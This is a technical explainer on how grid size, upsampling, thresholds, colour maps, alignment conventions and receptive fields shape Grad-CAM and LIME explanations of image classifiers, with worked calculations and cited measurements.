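# Resolution and granularity artifacts in Grad-CAM and LIME explanations of image classifiers

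## What Grad-CAM and LIME show, and the size of the units they work in

Grad-CAM and LIME, both from 2016, use colour or highlighting to show which parts of an image led a classifier to label it as it did. Engineers and medical researchers use them to look for faults in a trained classifier and to check whether it relies on sensible evidence. Both methods work in units larger than a pixel. Grad-CAM computes one value for each cell of a coarse grid, then stretches the grid over the image. LIME uses another algorithm to cut the image into patches, then computes one value for each patch. The smooth transitions in a Grad-CAM picture therefore come largely from the stretching, and the crisp borders in a LIME picture largely from the cutting, but a viewer can easily mistake them for information about the classifier.

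An image classifier is a program that takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a number, the class score, for each class it has learned. Most classifiers first compute a raw score for each class, which can be any number, and then use the softmax function to convert these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Grad-CAM works from the raw score, and LIME usually works from the probability. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a photograph for which Google's Inception network returned probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador".

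Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer has a set of small filters, each of which detects one pattern, such as an edge in the early layers or something more like a wheel or an ear in the late ones. The layer slides each filter across its input and records how strongly the pattern is present at each position. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, whose positions are called cells. The grids usually shrink from the early layers to the late ones. In ResNet-50, a common network, the final feature maps have 7×7 cells for an image of 224×224 pixels. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), a paper on children's chest X-rays, uses this 7×7 grid for its Grad-CAM pictures.

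An attribution map assigns each part of an image a value for how much it contributed to the classifier's output. Grad-CAM's heatmap and LIME's highlighted patches are both attribution maps.

### The two methods

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that computes a map for one class from the feature maps in one layer of the network, usually the last convolutional layer. The method estimates how strongly the raw class score would respond to an increase in each feature map's values, and uses that estimate as the feature map's weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps cell by cell and sets negative sums to zero, which leaves only support for the class. The result has as many cells as each feature map, and upsampling enlarges it to the size of the image by filling in values between the cells. The method is fast because it needs only one forward pass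 and part of a backward pass through the network. Selvaraju and colleagues call the map coarse. They write that it easily locates the cat in a photograph, but its low resolution leaves unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular.

LIME doesn't need access to the inside of the classifier. A segmentation algorithm first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of pixels that are close in colour and position. LIME then makes copies of the image, 1,000 by default, and in each copy hides a random selection of superpixels behind a replacement such as grey or the patch's own mean colour. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a surrogate, a simple linear model that predicts the class score from which superpixels were visible. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. Each superpixel gets one weight. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau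 and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the usual picture, which highlights the few superpixels with the largest positive weights, typically five. Because LIME runs the classifier so many times, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes per image for the Inception network in 2016.

Both methods remain in use. *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* (2026) applies them side by side to a malaria classifier. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, a newer type of network that it was not designed for. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) study how the choice of patches changes LIME's results on scanned pages. Grad-CAM is far more common in some fields. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* counted it in 31 of 127 studies and LIME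 in one.

### Pixels per value

For a 224×224 image, a 7×7 Grad-CAM grid has 49 values, one for each square of 32×32 (1,024) pixels. Upsampling produces a number for every pixel, but it computes those numbers from the same 49 values. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map with a single value per cell cannot represent detail finer than one cell. The older VGG network has a 14×14 grid in its last convolutional layers, so each cell covers 256 pixels.

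In LIME, the number of units depends on how the image is segmented. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME with default settings on photographs from a large recognition contest and found about 60 superpixels per image on average. InceptionV3, one of the three networks they tested, takes 299×299-pixel images, so each weight covers about 1,490 pixels on average, though superpixels within an image differ in size.

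| Map | Image | Units | Pixels per unit | Share of the image per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 224×224 | 49 cells | 1,024 | 2.0% |
| Grad-CAM, VGG | 224×224 | 196 cells | 256 | 0.5% |
| LIME, InceptionV3 | 299×299 | about 60 superpixels | about 1,490 | about 1.7% |

A ResNet-50 cell and an average superpixel cover nearly the same share of the image. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* prefers Grad-CAM to superpixel methods partly because its localisation is "sharper", but the number of units gives that preference little support, at least for ordinary photographs. The two kinds of map still look very different because the shapes in them differ. A Grad-CAM heatmap fades gradually because upsampling blends neighbouring cells. A LIME patch often follows the outline of an ear or a leaf because the segmentation algorithm groups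 pixels by colour. This happens before LIME runs the classifier, so the outline would be the same for any other classifier.

### What a coloured area can support

Suppose a map for the class "dog" colours an area around the animal's head. A reader may conclude that evidence for "dog" lies somewhere in that area, or may draw the stronger conclusion that all of the area is evidence or that nothing outside it is. People switch between these claims without noticing, but a coarse unit supports the first much better than the other two.

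A highlighted coarse unit is best read as meaning that something inside it mattered to the classifier. Garreau and Mardaoui calculated LIME's output for an artificial classifier whose score is 1 if a fixed set of pixels is bright and 0 if any of them is dark. When the whole set falls inside one superpixel and LIME uses black as its replacement color, that superpixel gets a weight of about 1 and every other superpixel gets 0. LIME has found the right superpixel, but the picture highlights all 1,490 of its pixels, and the classifier may depend on only a dozen. A reader who takes every highlighted pixel as evidence would then be wrong about nearly all of them. Grad-CAM has the same limit because it gives each cell a single number, which cannot show that only the left half of the cell mattered.

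The evidence the network used may not lie within the area that Grad-CAM highlights. Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that, because Grad-CAM averages gradients, it sometimes highlights places the network did not use. A cell's receptive field, the set of input pixels that can influence it, is also usually much larger than the square of image beneath it.

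The weakest of these readings is that nothing outside the highlighted region mattered, partly because LIME pictures normally leave out everything below the top few weights. The computation can miss evidence too. In one of Draelos and Carin's examples, the Grad-CAM map suggests that a network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while their own method, HiResCAM, shows contributions from other parts of the scene. In LIME, as Garreau and Mardaoui note, an important superpixel can get a weight near zero if its replacement looks much like the original. For example, replacing a patch of plain snow with its mean colour barely changes the image.

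It is often enough to know that a classifier relied on something within a large patch of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 people, first without LIME pictures and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Snow fills a large part of a photograph, so large patches are enough to reveal it. Identification codes printed on scanned pages are smaller, and Telnoff and colleagues found that superpixels often obscure a classifier's reliance on them.

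### Faithfulness and localisation

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the classifier used. Localisation is how well the map overlaps the object or finding that a person has marked. A faithful map localises badly whenever the classifier gets the right answer from the wrong part of the image. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that a winning entry in PASCAL VOC, a contest in recognising everyday objects, identified trains by the presence of rails. A faithful map for that classifier would colour the rails and leave the train blank, while a map that coloured the train would localise well but hide the classifier's reliance on rails.

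The same classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark, which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) found in about a fifth of the contest's horse pictures. Such a watermark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is unrelated to what the label means.

Coarse units make the train case harder to diagnose. Rails run directly under wheels, and both can fall within one cell of 32×32 pixels. If a map highlights that cell, a reader can't tell from it whether the classifier uses the rails or the wheels.

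Localisation is easy to measure because people can draw boxes around objects, but there is no such reference for faithfulness, which is how well a map shows what the network used. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object that comparing a map with human boxes only measures how well it imitates human judgement. Selvaraju and colleagues tested both properties. For faithfulness, they masked one patch at a time in 2,510 images, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the changes with the map. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, which works at the level of pixels, and 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is higher but still weak.

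A coarse map can also get a high localisation score if the test is lenient. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods, and Grad-CAM and its relatives scored highest on convolutional networks when the test was whether the map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. Testing against pixel-level outlines showed that much of that lead came from the leniency of the box test.

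### Deletion, insertion and intersection over union

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests of faithfulness that need no human annotation. Deletion removes pixels from the image, from most to least important according to the map, and tracks the class probability. If the map is right, the probability drops early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an image with the detail removed and restores pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

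Both tests need a replacement for the missing pixels, and the choice affects the result. For example, if the region restored to a blank canvas happens to be oval, the classifier may predict a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

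The scores also depend on how coarse the map is. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid size of a single method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. A better score on either metric therefore doesn't establish that a map is closer to what the classifier used.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures localisation by comparing the area marked by the map with the area marked by a human. Researchers first convert the map to a yes-or-no area, usually by keeping every pixel above some threshold. They then divide the area the two markings share by the total area they cover together, which gives a score from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical areas. The size of the unit limits the score for small targets. If a finding of 16×16 pixels lies inside a cell of 32×32 and the map marks exactly that cell, the IoU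 is 256 divided by 1,024, or 0.25, even though no other cell would score higher. Raising the threshold on the enlarged map does not reliably help, because the marked area usually shrinks towards the middle of the cell, regardless of where the finding lies.

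## Computing a Grad-CAM map and enlarging it to the size of the image

After computing the small grid of Grad-CAM values, the software enlarges the grid, rescales its values and maps them to colours. Each step can change how large or strong the evidence appears.

### The formula

Grad-CAM starts from the raw class score, written y here, and the feature maps of one convolutional layer. Aₖ(i, j) stands for the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z for the number of cells in the grid. The forward pass through the network produces these values. The backward pass produces a gradient for each of them, which is the amount by which y would rise per unit if that one value rose slightly and the rest of the layer stayed the same. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, then needs only two more steps. The weight of a feature map is the average of its gradients:

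αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The map's value in a cell is the weighted sum of all the feature maps there, with negative results set to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Here is the calculation for a grid of four cells and two feature maps, with invented numbers.

| Cell | A₁ | Gradient of A₁ | A₂ | Gradient of A₂ | Weighted sum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
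| Top right | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The gradients of the first feature map average 0.3 and those of the second −0.2, so these are the two weights. In the top-left cell, the weighted sum is 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 1.2. In the bottom-left cell, it is 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to zero.

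In the top-right cell, averaging the gradients hides support for the class. The cell's own gradients would give 0.3 × 1 + 0.0 × 2 = 0.3, but the averaged weights give −0.1, so the cell is left blank. To avoid this, methods such as HiResCAM and *SVD-Fusion CAM* keep a separate weight for each position.

In some networks, averaging the gradients loses no information. ResNet-50 averages each of its final feature maps over the whole grid and feeds the averages into a single linear layer. If that layer gives feature map k the weight wₖ, then every gradient in the feature map equals wₖ/Z, and so does their average. Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the weighted sums of all 49 cells add up to the raw class score, apart from a constant that the linear layer adds. Selvaraju and colleagues use a similar derivation to show that Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping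 (CAM), which works only on networks built this way. VGG sends its last feature maps through several more layers that treat each position differently, so the average gradient is only an approximation.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested the effect of removing negative values. For photographs from the ImageNet contest, they drew a box around the largest bright area of each map and compared it with a box drawn by a person. The error rate was 59.65% with the negative values removed and 74.98% with them left in. They attribute this difference to negative areas tending to belong to another object, such as the dog when the class is "tiger cat". Using the largest gradient instead of the average made almost no difference to the error rate (59.96%).

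Removing the negative values from the map improves localisation, but it also hides evidence against the class. Areas that lowered the class score look as blank as areas that had no effect on it. Reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them can distinguish the two. Selvaraju and colleagues did this to find the areas whose removal would make a network more confident.

### Where the grid size comes from

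A convolutional network shrinks its grids by moving a filter two positions at a time, or by pooling, which reduces each 2×2 block of values to one. Either operation halves the grid's width and height. A layer's total stride is the distance between neighbouring cells, in pixels of the input image, and it doubles with each halving.

ResNet-50 halves the grid five times, from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, so its last convolutional layer has a stride of 32. VGG also halves the grid five times, but the fifth halving comes after the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM on VGG works on a 14×14 grid with a stride of 16.

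Giving the network a larger image adds cells without making them smaller. For a 448×448 image, ResNet-50 produces a 14×14 grid in which each cell is still 32 pixels wide. People more often shrink their images to fit the network. Shrinking a scan from 2,240 pixels wide to 224 makes each cell span 320 pixels of the original. If the software then lays the heatmap over the full-size scan, the resulting picture doesn't show that cell size.

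### Choosing a layer

One way to sharpen the map is to compute it from an earlier layer, where the grid is finer. An early layer's 56×56 grid has 64 times as many values as a 7×7 grid, and each cell spans only four pixels. But most people use the last layer, and Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that maps from early layers are often noisy and differ less between classes.

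Selvaraju and colleagues had already found this in 2016. They computed maps for "tiger cat" at successive layers of VGG and AlexNet, and localisation became steadily worse towards the input. In a 200-layer ResNet, Grad-CAM could locate the cat and the dog from any block in the last group, where the grid size stays the same. It failed to find the right animal in earlier groups, which have finer grids.

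The reason is that Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. An early filter may detect vertical edges, which occur on the cat, the dog and the sofa. If the filter's average gradient is positive, all three are highlighted, because the same weight applies to the cat's edges, which matter to the classification, and to the sofa's, which don't. The average gradient is also less meaningful in early layers. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Winsor-CAM* that gradients there can switch between positive and negative, because a feature can raise the class score when later layers combine it with some features and lower it when they combine it with others. A late filter may detect something like a cat's ear and produce values near zero everywhere else. Its feature map already shows where the ears are, so one weight is enough to indicate whether ears count.

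If this explanation is right, depth should matter even when the grid size doesn't change. *MalariAI* (2026), a paper on malaria in blood smears, includes a small test of this. Its classifier takes crops of single blood cells, and the maps come from Grad-CAM++, a variant that averages the gradients differently. At first the maps concentrated on the annotated blood cell no better than chance. The researchers then tried four successive blocks of the same trained network. Two of the blocks had a 4×4 grid, and only the deeper of these two beat chance by more than a trivial margin.

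Averaging the maps from all layers with equal weight doesn't solve the problem either. Wall and colleagues did this for every convolutional layer in each of six networks and measured the overlap (IoU) with outlined objects in everyday photographs. For correctly classified images, the average had a lower IoU than the last layer alone in five of the six networks, including ResNet-50 (0.334 against 0.354). DenseNet121 was the exception, with 0.428 against 0.390. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reviews several more selective ways of combining layers, but simply choosing an earlier layer in ordinary Grad-CAM usually makes the map more detailed while shifting it from the right object to the wrong things.

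### Vision transformers

Vision transformers also produce coarse maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. Its layers exchange information between the tokens but keep their number the same, so an earlier layer offers no finer grid. The common models ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 are named for their patch width of 16 pixels. They divide a 224×224-pixel image into 14×14 patches, the same grid as VGG's.

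To apply Grad-CAM, software puts the tokens back in the positions of their patches and treats each number in a token as one channel. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) did this for both models in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, using the last block and enlarging the result the same way as for a convolutional network.

They scored the maps on photographs in which cats and dogs had been outlined. If an outline contains K pixels, the score is the share of the map's K highest pixels that fall inside it. ViT-B/16 scored 0.313 and ViT-L/16 scored 0.315, while a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 0.458 from a grid with a quarter as many cells. The animals fill 29.7% of the average image, so a random map would score about 0.30. The transformers' finer grid therefore barely helped locate the animal. One likely reason is that every token can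 take in information from the whole image, so its position need not match that of the evidence.

### Enlarging a single hot cell

The usual way to enlarge the grid is bilinear upsampling. It places each cell's value at the centre of the cell's square. Every pixel in between gets a weighted mean of the values at the four nearest centres, and each centre's weight falls linearly with horizontal and with vertical distance.

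Suppose that one cell in the interior of a 7×7 grid has the value 1 and the other 48 have 0. A pixel that lies dx pixels across and dy pixels up or down from the centre of the hot cell gets the value

(1 − |dx|/32) × (1 − |dy|/32)

as long as both distances are below 32, and 0 otherwise. For example, a pixel 8 across and 8 up gets 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. The middle of each side of the cell's square gets 0.5 and each corner gets 0.25. The value reaches zero only in line with the neighbouring centres.

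The result is a smooth bump 64 pixels wide and 64 high, produced by a single cell's value. It covers 4,096 pixels, which is four times the area of the cell and about 8% of the image. In 628 of these pixels, the map is above half the cell's value. They form a diamond with bulging sides that just fits inside the square of the cell.

This calculation does not depend on what lay inside the cell. Whether the value came from five dark pixels in one corner or from a texture that filled all 1,024 pixels, the same 628 pixels come out above half, the brightest point is in the middle and the colour fades at the same rate.

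Cells at the edge of the image, which make up 24 of the 49 cells in a 7×7 grid, have no neighbour on the outer side, so the routine repeats their value up to the border. A hot cell on one side of the image has 826 pixels above half the cell's value, and a hot cell in a corner has 925, nearly 50% more than one in the interior. A label or scale bar in the corner of a picture can therefore appear larger than an equally influential object in the middle.

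### Where a small mark appears

Bilinear upsampling can't create a peak between two cell centres, because a weighted mean never exceeds the largest of its inputs. Unless neighbouring cells tie, the brightest point of an enlarged 7×7 map therefore lies at one of 49 points, spaced 32 pixels apart, wherever the evidence is in the image.

If a mark of 4×4 pixels lies in the corner of a cell and only that cell responds to it, the map peaks at the centre of the cell. The middle of the mark is 14 pixels horizontally and 14 pixels vertically from that peak, a distance of almost 20 pixels. The map's value is 0.32 at the middle of the mark and only 0.37 at the mark's nearest pixel to the peak, so an outline around everything above 0.5 excludes the whole mark. For a single pixel in the very corner of the cell, the distance from the peak is about 22 pixels.

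A mark that crosses a cell border looks larger on the map than a mark of the same size inside one cell. Suppose a 16×16-pixel mark lies half in one cell and half in the next, and each cell picks up half of the evidence. Scaling the map to its own maximum raises both cells to 1. The enlarged map then shows a ridge 96 pixels long, with a flat top between the two cell centres, and 1,652 pixels are above half the maximum, compared with 628 for a mark inside one cell. If the mark sits where four cells meet, the number is 3,700.

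| Position of a 16×16 mark | Cells at full value | Pixels above half | IoU with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of one cell | 1 | 628 | 0.41 |
| Corner of one cell | 1 | 628 | 0.22 |
| Across the border of two cells | 2 | 1,652 | 0.15 |
| Where four cells meet | 4 | 3,700 | 0.07 |

The map with the lowest IoU is in one sense the most accurate, since its bright area is centred on the mark. This also requires the mark to be split evenly between the two cells. If 12 of its 16 columns lie in the left-hand cell and the evidence divides in proportion, the values after scaling are 1 and 0.33, and the peak stays at the centre of the left-hand cell, four pixels outside the mark.

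These figures assume that a cell responds only to the pixels directly beneath it. In a real network, neighbouring cells usually respond too, which makes the bright area larger. Such small targets are not unusual. In a set of chest X-rays that Cedro and Chlebus used, the experts' outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) covered an average of 709 pixels after resizing, less than the area of one ResNet-50 cell.

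Grad-CAM maps can also miss thin objects, because these fill little of each grid cell they cross. Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps as a starting point for outlining objects, and in one failed case the maps left out some very thin bicycles. The researchers suspected that the 14×14 grid was the cause.

### Scaling, thresholds and colours

The values in the grid have no fixed unit, so software scales them before display. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a paper on finding animals in aerial photographs, describes the common procedure for maps of this family, which is to enlarge the map, subtract its minimum value, divide so that the maximum becomes 1, and lay the result over the image.

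Scaling each map to its own range removes information about its overall strength. A map with cells of 0.012 and 0.004 would produce the same picture as the small example above, which had cells of 1.2 and 0.4. The display code of AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, adds 0.0000001 to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero when a map is empty, but a map whose largest value is 0.00001 still reaches 99% of full brightness. Equally red areas in the maps for "cat" and "dog" therefore don't show that the two classes had equal support.

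Scaling every map to a maximum of 1 discards information that can be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a test in which a method had to point to the object for each of a network's five most likely classes, or reject the class if the map's maximum was too low. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58% of cases, against 60.30% for an earlier method called c-MWP. Rejecting classes this way can only work if the maximum tends to be lower for classes that are absent from the image.

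Subtracting the minimum can also create contrast. If the 49 values run from 5.0 to 6.0, the strongest cell is only 20% higher than the weakest, but the picture shows the strongest at full brightness and the weakest as blank.

The order of the steps has a smaller effect. AiTLAS scales the grid and then enlarges it, while MMAction2's *Source code for mmaction.utils.gradcam_utils*, from a video toolkit, enlarges first. The centre of a 32-pixel cell falls between pixels, so if scaling comes first, the brightest pixels of the bump reach only 0.97. Scaling after enlargement raises them to 1 and everything else in proportion, which increases the number of pixels above 0.5 from 628 to 680.

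The choice of threshold matters far more. For the single hot cell, a threshold of 80% of the maximum leaves 84 pixels, 50% leaves 628 and 15% leaves 2,320. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% to draw boxes around objects, which makes sense for animals and vehicles that fill much of a photograph. On a ResNet-50 grid, it would turn one hot cell into a box 54 pixels wide. Wall and colleagues used Otsu's method, which sets a threshold for each map by finding the best division between its light and dark pixels. This avoids an arbitrary number, but the method still divides the interpolated bump, so the outline is still a product of the enlargement.

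Colour scales also add boundaries to the map. AiTLAS defaults to JET, a rainbow scale that runs from blue through cyan, green and yellow to red. Its hue changes are much more noticeable in some parts of the scale than in others, so an even slope looks like a set of rings with a red core. When a single cell is hot, the core appears around the cell's centre, wherever the evidence was. JET also colours zero values blue, which a viewer may mistake for weak evidence. MMAction2 defaults to viridis, which brightens evenly from dark purple to yellow. It shows the slope more clearly, but the slope still comes from interpolation.

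### Alignment

Resizing routines also differ in where they place the centre of each cell in the enlarged image. The natural choice is to keep everything in proportion, so that each value sits in the middle of the 32 pixels its cell spans. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, this setting is align_corners=False. With align_corners=True, the routine instead moves the outermost centres to the outermost pixels and stretches the rest of the grid to fit.

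According to the comments in Debian's *upsampling.py*, a copy of a PyTorch source file, this stretching does not align input and output pixels proportionally and was PyTorch's default up to version 0.3.1. torchsample's *About Align Corners* describes a separate fault in another library, TensorFlow 1, whose bilinear routine shifted the result up and to the left by placing each value at the top-left corner of its cell. In *Bilinear down/upsampling, aligning pixel grids, and that infamous GPU half pixel offset*, Wronski (2021) discusses a similar naive scheme that keeps the original values in place and fills the gaps with averages.

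For a 7×7 grid enlarged to 224 pixels, the centres of the columns land at these horizontal positions, counting pixels from zero:

| Convention | First column | Middle column | Last column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 15.5 | 111.5 | 207.5 |
| Corners aligned | 0 | 111.5 | 223 |
| TensorFlow 1 default | 0 | 96 | 192 |

Aligning the corners leaves the middle of the image in place but pushes the outer cells outwards by up to 15.5 pixels. The old TensorFlow routine moves the whole map by 15.5 pixels, about half a cell. These shifts occur both horizontally and vertically, so a peak can end up almost 22 pixels from its proper place. A half-pixel error would be harmless in ordinary photo editing, where the enlargement is small, but it grows with the enlargement factor, which is 32 here. Anyone who measures the distance between a peak and a finding should check this setting first, especially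 in older code. A simple test is to enlarge a grid with a single hot cell and see where the peak lands.

### Smooth or blocky

Nearest-neighbour upsampling gives each pixel the value of the cell it lies in, so a hot cell becomes a uniform square of 32×32 pixels with hard edges. This is the default mode of PyTorch's resizing function, *torch.nn.functional.interpolate*, but Wall and colleagues report that most Grad-CAM software uses bilinear upsampling. They consider the blocky map arguably more faithful to how a convolutional network works and the smooth bilinear one easier to interpret, and they warn that the choice can bias a viewer's sense of how precise a map is.

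Their measurements suggest that smoothing contributes little. They enlarged the same last-layer maps both ways for six networks and compared them with outlined objects. For correctly classified images, the smooth maps had a higher IoU in every network, but only by 0.005 to 0.015, while scores within a network typically varied between images by more than ten times as much. In ResNet-50, the IoU was 0.354 for smooth maps and 0.347 for blocky ones. The faithfulness tests gave conflicting results, with smooth maps doing better on deletion (0.320 against 0.352, where lower is better) and blocky maps on insertion (0.789 against 0.760, where higher is better). Bicubic upsampling, a third method that fits smoother curves through the values, gave nearly the same results as bilinear.

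The small gain in IoU is unsurprising, since animals and vehicles have rounded outlines, which a rounded patch fits slightly better than a square one. The gain doesn't mean that the smooth map follows the object's outline. Domeniconi and colleagues note that enlarging a 7×7 or 14×14 grid this much introduces artifacts and obscures fine detail.

Showing the map as blocks can also mislead, because a square at full brightness can suggest that all of its 1,024 pixels mattered equally. But a viewer can see at once that the squares form a grid and that their edges are unrelated to the object. Smoothing hides the grid, so a bright spot that happens to lie over a nodule or an eye looks as if Grad-CAM had located it to within a few pixels.

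Someone who prefers the smooth picture can draw the cell borders over it as thin lines, or show the blocky version beside it. The caption should give the layer, the grid size, the threshold and the maximum before scaling. For ResNet-50, there is also room to print the 49 values.

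## Checking that a highlighted area was seen and used by the network

Laying a Grad-CAM grid over an image assumes that each cell responds to the pixels beneath it. If a cell responds to distant pixels, the heatmap can highlight an area away from the evidence. Grad-CAM also gives each feature map a single weight, which assumes that the later layers use the map in the same way everywhere. It can therefore highlight a cell that the later layers do not use. The heatmap looks equally convincing when either assumption fails, but both are fairly easy to check for a given network.

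### Which pixels can influence a cell

A single 3×3 filter takes in three rows and three columns of its input. A second 3×3 layer on top of it widens the field by one pixel on each side, and a third widens it again, so a cell after three such layers can respond to 7×7 pixels. The field grows faster once the network has shrunk its grid, because each step on the smaller grid spans several pixels of the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim give the general formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). If layer l has filters kₗ positions wide and moves them sₗ positions at a time, the receptive field is r pixels wide, where

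r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁

Each cell in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, although it covers a square only 16 pixels wide. In the PyTorch version of ResNet-50, the receptive field is 427 pixels wide, nearly twice the width of a 224-pixel image. As a result, 36 of the 49 cells in its 7×7 grid can respond to every pixel in the image. The other 13, in the top row and the left column, miss only a narrow strip at the opposite edge, and the cell in the top-left corner can still respond to 91% of the pixels.

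These are theoretical receptive fields, which include every pixel that can affect the cell's value, however slightly. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how influence is distributed within the field, using the gradient of the cell's value with respect to each pixel. They called the region where this influence is not negligible the effective receptive field.

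Influence is strongest in the middle of the field because more paths lead from there to the cell. In one dimension, with three layers of filters three positions wide, the seven pixels in the field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the cell. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one, so the middle nine of the 49 pixels account for about half of all paths. Luo and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions such as random weights, the distribution of influence approaches a Gaussian as layers are added. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to that number, so the effective field takes up a shrinking share of the theoretical one.

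A network for labelling street scenes had a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels wide, but its effective receptive field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and almost 150 afterwards.

In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) tested the standard ResNets on 224-pixel images. They computed the gradient of the average value of the central cell in the final 7×7 grid with respect to every pixel. They kept the positive gradients, averaged them over a large set of bird photographs, and fitted a Gaussian to the result. The last column gives the Gaussian's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

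| Network (PyTorch) | Theoretical receptive field, pixels | Spread of influence, horizontal and vertical, pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 77 and 74 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96 and 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 65 and 62 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 and 61 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 61 and 59 |

The theoretical field more than triples from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, but the measured spread stays at about 60 pixels, which is still wide for a cell that the heatmap draws as a 32-pixel square. If the fitted curve for ResNet-101 is right, only about 5% of the influence on the central cell comes from the pixels directly beneath it, compared with 2% if the cell responded equally to the whole image. Even the 96-pixel-wide block of nine cells centered on that cell accounts for a little under 40%.

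*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports another measurement of the influence on ResNet-101's central cell, made with 50 photographs enlarged to 1,024×1,024 pixels. Half of the influence came from a central square covering 3.2% of the image's area, and 99% came from a square covering 22.4%. The smaller square is 183 pixels wide and would cover two thirds of the area of a 224×224-pixel image, so the network is less local than these percentages suggest. The Gaussian that Kim and colleagues fitted gives a narrower square for half the influence, about 115 pixels wide. Both squares span several cells.

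Networks with wide filters spread the influence even further. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* tested a network with filters up to 31 positions wide, and a square had to cover 43.2% of the image to contain half of the influence. A finding about ResNets may therefore not apply to a newer convolutional network, even if the grid has the same number of cells.

### Where the receptive field is centred

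A cell's receptive field may not be centred on the cell's square. Araujo and colleagues show that if every layer pads its input by (k − 1)/2 positions on each side, the receptive fields are centred on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on. PyTorch's ResNet-50 pads its layers this way, so the receptive fields of its seven columns of cells are centred on pixels 0 to 192, while proportional upsampling places the cells' values at 15.5 to 207.5. Each receptive field is centred on the top-left corner of its cell's square.

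In VGG, which shrinks its grid by 2×2 pooling, the two sets of centres coincide. The old TensorFlow resizing routine places the values at 0 to 192, which happens to match the receptive-field centres of PyTorch's ResNet-50. A shift of half a cell is small compared with a spread of 60 pixels, but it can affect the measured distance from a peak to a small finding.

Neighbouring pixels can also differ in influence. Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern of strong and weak pixels inside the bell curve. It arises when a filter with an odd width moves two positions at a time, because the filter then covers some inputs twice and others only once. ResNets do this in several layers, and the imbalance accumulates. In the researchers' tests, the pattern slightly helped ordinary classification but made it harder for a network to detect small perturbations. The pattern is much finer than a Grad-CAM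 cell, so a Grad-CAM map can't show it.

### Tracing single cells back to pixels

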